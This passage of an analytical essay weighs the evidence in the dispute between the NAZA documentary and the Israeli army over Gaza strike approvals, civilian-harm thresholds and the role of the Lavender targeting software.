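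Israel's political leaders focused on the film's makers and interviewees. Culture Minister Miki Zohar accused the directors of treason, Columbia Journalism Review reported, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu proposed revoking the citizenship of anyone who defames Israeli soldiers. On 11 October Netanyahu asked the army's chief of staff, the head of the Shin Bet security service and the attorney general to investigate the participants and bring them to justice. He called the film's account "false, misleading and biased", according to Caligari's *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Participants in NAZA*. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* reported that the alleged offences included security breaches and criminal defamation. His request is hard to reconcile with the army's doubt about whether the interviewees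 had served at all, since people who never served would have few military secrets to reveal.

The army's most substantial reply was that intelligence officers see only part of the process. In i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official described seven stages and said the interviewees had all worked in the first:

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
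2. A different intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target.
3. Operational planners choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect.
4. Military lawyers review the plan and can impose conditions or send it back.
5. An operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike, and can change or cancel it.
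7. A separate unit assesses the results.

An analyst might, for example, see an early estimate of 60 civilian deaths and later learn that the strike took place. Before the strike, planners might have chosen a smaller bomb or a different hour, or new data might have shown that most residents had left, lowering the final estimate to ten. The analyst would honestly remember a strike approved at 60. The official thought that the interviewee who described fixed numbers had probably made a related mistake, confusing the threshold for requiring higher-level approval with permission to kill that many people.

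The army repeated the argument in a formal rebuttal on 1 October. In a statement quoted by Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, it said its directives had never given "automatic authorization" to endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It also said the directives did not allow officers to treat an evacuation warning as permission to ignore civilians who had stayed. The army said its assessments after strikes had prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents. It now said the interviewees "usually" described only the early stages, a weaker claim than the official's.

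The army also complained that the directors had left out the planners who work to reduce civilian harm, the legal advisers and the commanders who approve or reject strikes, according to Shapiro's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026). It said the film cited no directives or records from the time and gave no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). The army had not received a copy of the film and relied on press coverage, the directors' statements and the account of a representative who attended a screening. The army found it paradoxical that the directors treated its estimates of civilian harm as a sign of indifference, when the law requires such assessments.

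Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, accepted that all 24 witnesses might be truthful about what they saw. But he noted that one called himself a "small cog", and that the man who reported the approval for 500 said he did not know how many people had died. Grobman also argued that an estimate of 20 deaths covers only one side of the proportionality judgment, leaving out the value of the target and the harm that could come from not striking.

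The Guardian, which put the film online on 7 December 2026, disputed the claim that the witnesses had seen only the early stages. It said some had taken part in several stages, including final approval, and that it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents and other confidential sources. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) carried that reply and also reported that the army had not yet released figures for the civilians and fighters killed in the disputed strikes.

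## Where the two accounts conflict, and what the evidence shows

### How independent the sources are

Much of the public evidence comes from one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who wrote the April 2024 report on Lavender and the November 2023 investigation before it, and co-directed the film NAZA. Because the witnesses are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether any of the six officers in the Lavender report are also among the 24 in the film. Treating the articles and the film as separate confirmation may therefore mean counting some people twice.

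The New York Times investigation is a stronger check. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets, and reviewed dozens of military records. Kingsley establishes only one overlap with +972, which had already reported that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant because Lavender listed him. He does not say whether the three officers who told the Times about this had also spoken to Abraham. Even if all six of Abraham's officers had also spoken to the Times, they would be less than a quarter of its sources with direct experience of targeting.

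The army's concessions are even better evidence, since it had little reason to concede anything false. It accepts that its rules changed after 7 October, that the level of approval required depends on how many civilians are at risk, and that it sometimes estimated how many people were in a building from the neighbourhood's evacuation rate. Other claims have much less support. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warned that reporting on the software was limited and hard to verify.

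| Reported figure | Support | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 civilians in a strike on a junior operative | Abraham's officers, and the order of 7 October reported by Kingsley | Denies a blanket authority and says thresholds determine who decides |
| A temporary drop to five | One of Abraham's officers | No specific reply |
| More than 100 civilians in a strike on a commander | Abraham's officers, and four officers interviewed by the Times | Denies it for strikes aimed only at a single commander |
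| 500 civilians for a single target | One man in NAZA | "Completely false" |
| A 10 percent error rate for Lavender | Abraham's officers | Denies that the software identifies militants |

If the army published its orders of 7 October and 5 November 2023, readers would know what the limits were but not how officers applied them.

### Permission or approval level

The same order can work as an approval level if a unit's officers still judge each strike, or as a permission if they don't. Officer A., one of Abraham's sources, said nobody made that judgment. The Times found a more mixed picture. A group of officers, often including a military lawyer, was usually meant to review each attack plan, and some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. But a dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about protocol after 7 October. Five senior officers described the mood with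 the same slang phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking an enemy without restraint. Five officers also said the army encouraged many intelligence staff to propose a certain number of targets each day.

The pace of the bombing left little time for review. At 430 targets a day, the army struck one about every three minutes and twenty seconds. Ten teams sharing the work around the clock would have had about half an hour per target. That might be enough for a target that analysts had researched before the war, but not for tracing the phones of a building's residents, which could take more than an hour. Kingsley reported that the air force used up much of its list of targets researched before the war within days.

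Airwars' count of very deadly strikes suggests that the higher limits had a large effect. It recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, more than five a day over the month's 25 days of war. At its average rate, the army would have hit about 10,700 targets in that time, roughly 80 for every strike on Airwars' list. Most strikes therefore probably killed fewer than 15 people, though Airwars can only count strikes that someone reported. The first reports of the November strike on the Malaka family's house took three days to emerge because the phone network was down.

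The count includes any fighters among the dead and covers every kind of target. It also doesn't measure how many deaths an officer expected. The toll in the Malaka house was many times the estimate the army's formula would have produced. An officer could also have approved a strike expecting 20 deaths and killed nobody because the family had left.

The IDF's denial about strikes expected to endanger more than 100 people applies only to strikes aimed solely at a single commander. One of the officers' examples is the strike on Ibrahim Biari, which hit Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, reports that within hours the army announced it had killed him "as part of a wide-scale strike" on his battalion's fighters and infrastructure. If that description is accurate, the denial does not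 cover this strike, and the officers and the army may both be telling the truth. Airwars estimates that the strike killed 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters.

The bombing of Shuja'iya on 2 December is harder to reconcile with the denial. B. said the army knew it would kill over 100 civilians, and the army named one man, the battalion commander Wisam Farhat, as its target. Either the army was also attacking other fighters or a military site, or one of the two statements is wrong. The target file should list the objectives and the expected deaths.

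The best evidence about the thousands of strikes on junior operatives would be the approval records, which could show how often officers refused strikes within their limits and whether they noted the target's value.

### Whether rank can determine the number

A preset limit on civilian deaths can safely replace a judgment on each strike only if it is low enough for the least valuable target it covers. Suppose that killing a lookout would justify two civilian deaths and killing the head of a rocket crew would justify 15. The law sets no such figures, but any real ones would raise the same problem. A limit of 20 would allow excessive harm in both cases, and a limit of 15 would allow it for the lookout. The order of 7 October covered lookouts and money changers as well as fighters, so its limit of 20 could not replace the legal judgment for all of them.

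In the war against Islamic State, the usual American limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was zero, which comes much closer to passing this test. Lattimer reported that the median limit in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars was in single digits, and that Britain and some other European countries accepted fewer civilian deaths than the United States. American officers fighting Islamic State had to call Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, for approval of a strike with a limit of 14 or 15. The Times reported that in October 2023 a mid-ranking Israeli officer could approve a strike that endangered more civilians than that.

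Lattimer also tried to estimate the death toll the army must have expected in Jabalia. The UN had registered more than 110,000 refugees in the camp's 1.4 square kilometres, and the bombs caused extensive destruction over at least 2,500 square metres. At that density, that area would hold nearly 200 people, or about 120 if two-fifths of the residents had left. The calculation is rough, but it supports his view that the army should have expected a toll close to the actual one.

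He concluded that American or British military lawyers would hardly have approved the strike. He also described the gap between the two sides' tolerance for civilian deaths as "several orders of magnitude". His own figures show a very large gap, but not one of that size. The 126 civilian deaths in Jabalia were about four times the American limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden, and eight or nine times the limits that required a call to Austin.

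The American comparison doesn't show whether Israel broke the law, because rules of engagement are partly policy and may be stricter than the law. Even with low limits, American and allied forces caused thousands of civilian casualties in Mosul and Raqqa, which Lattimer recalled as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". One of the main objections to the cut-off was that it obscured the duty to minimise harm even when expected casualties were below it.

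Defenders of the Israeli thresholds say the value of a target depends on the whole campaign. The retired general Charles Wald and Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior law-of-war adviser, wrote in an essay republished by JINSA that no manual specifies how much civilian risk is reasonable for each type of target, and that the law requires a reasonable judgment in the circumstances. The IDF (2024) argued that the threat from Hamas affected the advantage it expected from each strike. Oded Hen, a philosopher at Bar-Ilan University, noted in the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) that some military manuals and legal commentary allow a commander to consider the advantage of an attack as part of a wider operation. On this reasoning, killing one foot soldier brings a greater military advantage because it helps destroy Hamas's army.

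Lattimer replies that the advantage must still be concrete and result directly from the attack. The campaign argument may raise the military value of killing each foot soldier, but it doesn't follow that the same number of civilian deaths is acceptable for all of them. A commander who counts the benefits of the whole campaign should also count all the civilian deaths it causes.

Robert Goldman, a specialist in the law of war, said the army had often failed to uphold standards of civilian protection, almost as if it regarded civilians near military targets as voluntary human shields. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) quoted him in connection with a strike in Beit Lahia that October. An Israeli officer told the BBC off the record that the strike killed between 40 and 70 people and was aimed at a Hamas spotter with binoculars. Publicly,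 the army said it had hit Hamas fighters in a precise strike. In Just Security (2024), an independent task force reviewing Israel's use of American weapons reported "recurrent attacks launched despite foreseeably disproportionate harm" to civilians.

Both sides also cite overall death ratios. In December 2023 the army's spokesman Jonathan Conricus called two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter a "tremendously positive" ratio, according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025). In August 2025 Graham-Harrison and Abraham reported on a classified Israeli military database of dead fighters. Based on its figures, 17 percent of the 53,000 Palestinians killed as of that May were combatants, which is about 9,000 fighters, or nearly five civilians for each one. Abraham was again one of the reporters, but the data came from the army. The civilian share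 would be lower if the army had killed fighters it never identified.

A 2026 study from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, disputes the Gaza Health Ministry's data on the sex and age of the dead, but calls its own alternative scenario speculative. The total is less disputed. By January 2026, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000 deaths.

Hen argued that no overall ratio can establish whether a strike was lawful. An average of two civilians per fighter could include a strike on one lookout that was expected to kill 20 civilians. A high ratio could include strikes whose military value justified the expected deaths, or deaths that no reasonable commander could have foreseen. It is a good reason to investigate, but investigators would still need to know the expected civilian deaths and military advantage for each strike.

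### The choice to strike at home

The timing of the strikes must also satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. Andersin argued in her Lieber Institute article that setting up a system to help bomb family homes may breach this duty, as well as the principles of distinction and proportionality. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, objected particularly to bombing homes without confirming how many civilians were inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations, which put its forces at risk of breaking the law.

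The best reply to criticism of the strikes on homes is that the army may have had no other reliable chance to hit its targets. Wald and Corn wrote that a precaution is feasible only if the force can take it without compromising the expected military advantage. If the army could find a man only at home, waiting for him to leave might have meant losing him. Phone towers gave only a rough location, and a strike on a crowded street could have killed passers-by. Bombing a man at home is therefore not automatically a failure to take precautions.

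But A. described the home as the easiest place to attack and the army's first option. Military convenience is relevant to what is feasible, but it alone doesn't justify putting a family in much greater danger. The army also had better ways of locating people. According to Kingsley, officers who hacked a man's phone could sometimes tell which way he was facing and how many floors he had climbed. The army could presumably have used that information to track some targets when they were away from their families, though officers often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking men.

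The army's defenders also disagree about how much it knew. The IDF says that information in an intense war may be partial or out of date, but RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, by the researcher Noah Sylvia, credits the army with "near-comprehensive knowledge" of every target location and the casualties it should expect. If Sylvia is right, the army can rarely excuse a strike by saying it did not know a family was there. The army's claim that its estimates were highly accurate needs evidence if the information behind them was partial or out of date. Eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead in its reviews after strikes, which would have made the estimates almost impossible to check.

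The army's choice of pace also affected which precautions were feasible. The duty to take precautions applies to each strike, and an army can't excuse skipped checks merely by choosing a pace that leaves no time for them. By the Times' count, the Israeli army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024.

Kingsley reported that bombs weighing 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of what Israel dropped during the war's first two weeks. Two senior Israeli officials said the air force had destroyed whole office towers with one-ton bombs even when a smaller weapon could have killed the target. The army says it needed heavy bombs for tunnels and large structures, but that would not explain using one against a junior operative in an ordinary house.

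The tracking records could show how much choice the army had about where to strike the men. If they contain reliable locations for many of the men outside their homes, the army would have to explain why it waited until they were home. If the army almost never located them elsewhere, its argument about feasibility would be much stronger.

### Software or orders

The disagreement is about how meaningful the human decision to strike was. Hardly anyone claims that Lavender launched strikes by itself. Even Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, calls it a data processing system and says that a human decides separately whether to strike.

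In his RUSI analysis, Sylvia held people responsible for the strikes, concluding that they had approved every one knowing what it would do. He was writing about Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings to attack, but his argument also applies to Lavender. He doubted that any army would trust software to create targets by itself, and thought it more likely that analysts created them from patterns the software found. Military lawyers also had to sign off on every target, he wrote, even when there were hundreds in a day. He based his conclusion on how armies usually work and on Israel's known capabilities, not on testimony about how officers handled particular strikes.

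Michael Schmitt, the West Point legal scholar, defended the software itself in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argued that a tool that gathers everything known about a person can help an analyst avoid mistakes, and that failing to use it might sometimes breach the duty of precaution. He thought critics had taken the 20-second check out of context, because other steps should follow it. But he had no first-hand knowledge of how the army used Lavender, and he called reports that some analysts accepted its results without further assessment "especially troubling".

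Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute, gave more weight to the system's design in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Rehak said Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with data on a small number of confirmed militants and on everyone else, whose status is unknown, then scores each person by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants.

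A high Lavender score means that someone's data look like a militant's, as a relative's or a police officer's data also may. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Their description of Lavender draws on +972's reporting, so it helps explain how the errors could arise but does not independently confirm the officers' account.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argued that software provided the means to carry out what politicians intended. He cited the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets,"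 and told him to bring down buildings.

Ben Daniel argues that software then allowed the army to produce thousands of targets and approve each one as if it were a separate legal decision. He explains persuasively why a signature means little when an officer has only seconds to think. His claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is harder to accept, because an air force can destroy buildings without a list of names. The software mattered most for strikes on particular men at home, which required names, addresses and some way of knowing when they were there.

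The orders of 7 October opened foot soldiers' family homes to attack, and Lavender greatly increased the number of these homes the army could find. If the army had used Lavender under its prewar rules, it could have had a list of 37,000 names, but officers would rarely have had permission to bomb a foot soldier's family home. If it had issued the orders without the software, officers would have had that permission but would have found far fewer men to target. People also chose the cutoff score and approved the strikes, so the software's role does not reduce their responsibility.

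When Lavender wrongly marked someone as a militant and an officer checked only that the target was male, both the software's error and the weak check contributed to any deaths in the strike. The army could show how often this happened by matching each strike to the source of the target's name and the checks that followed.
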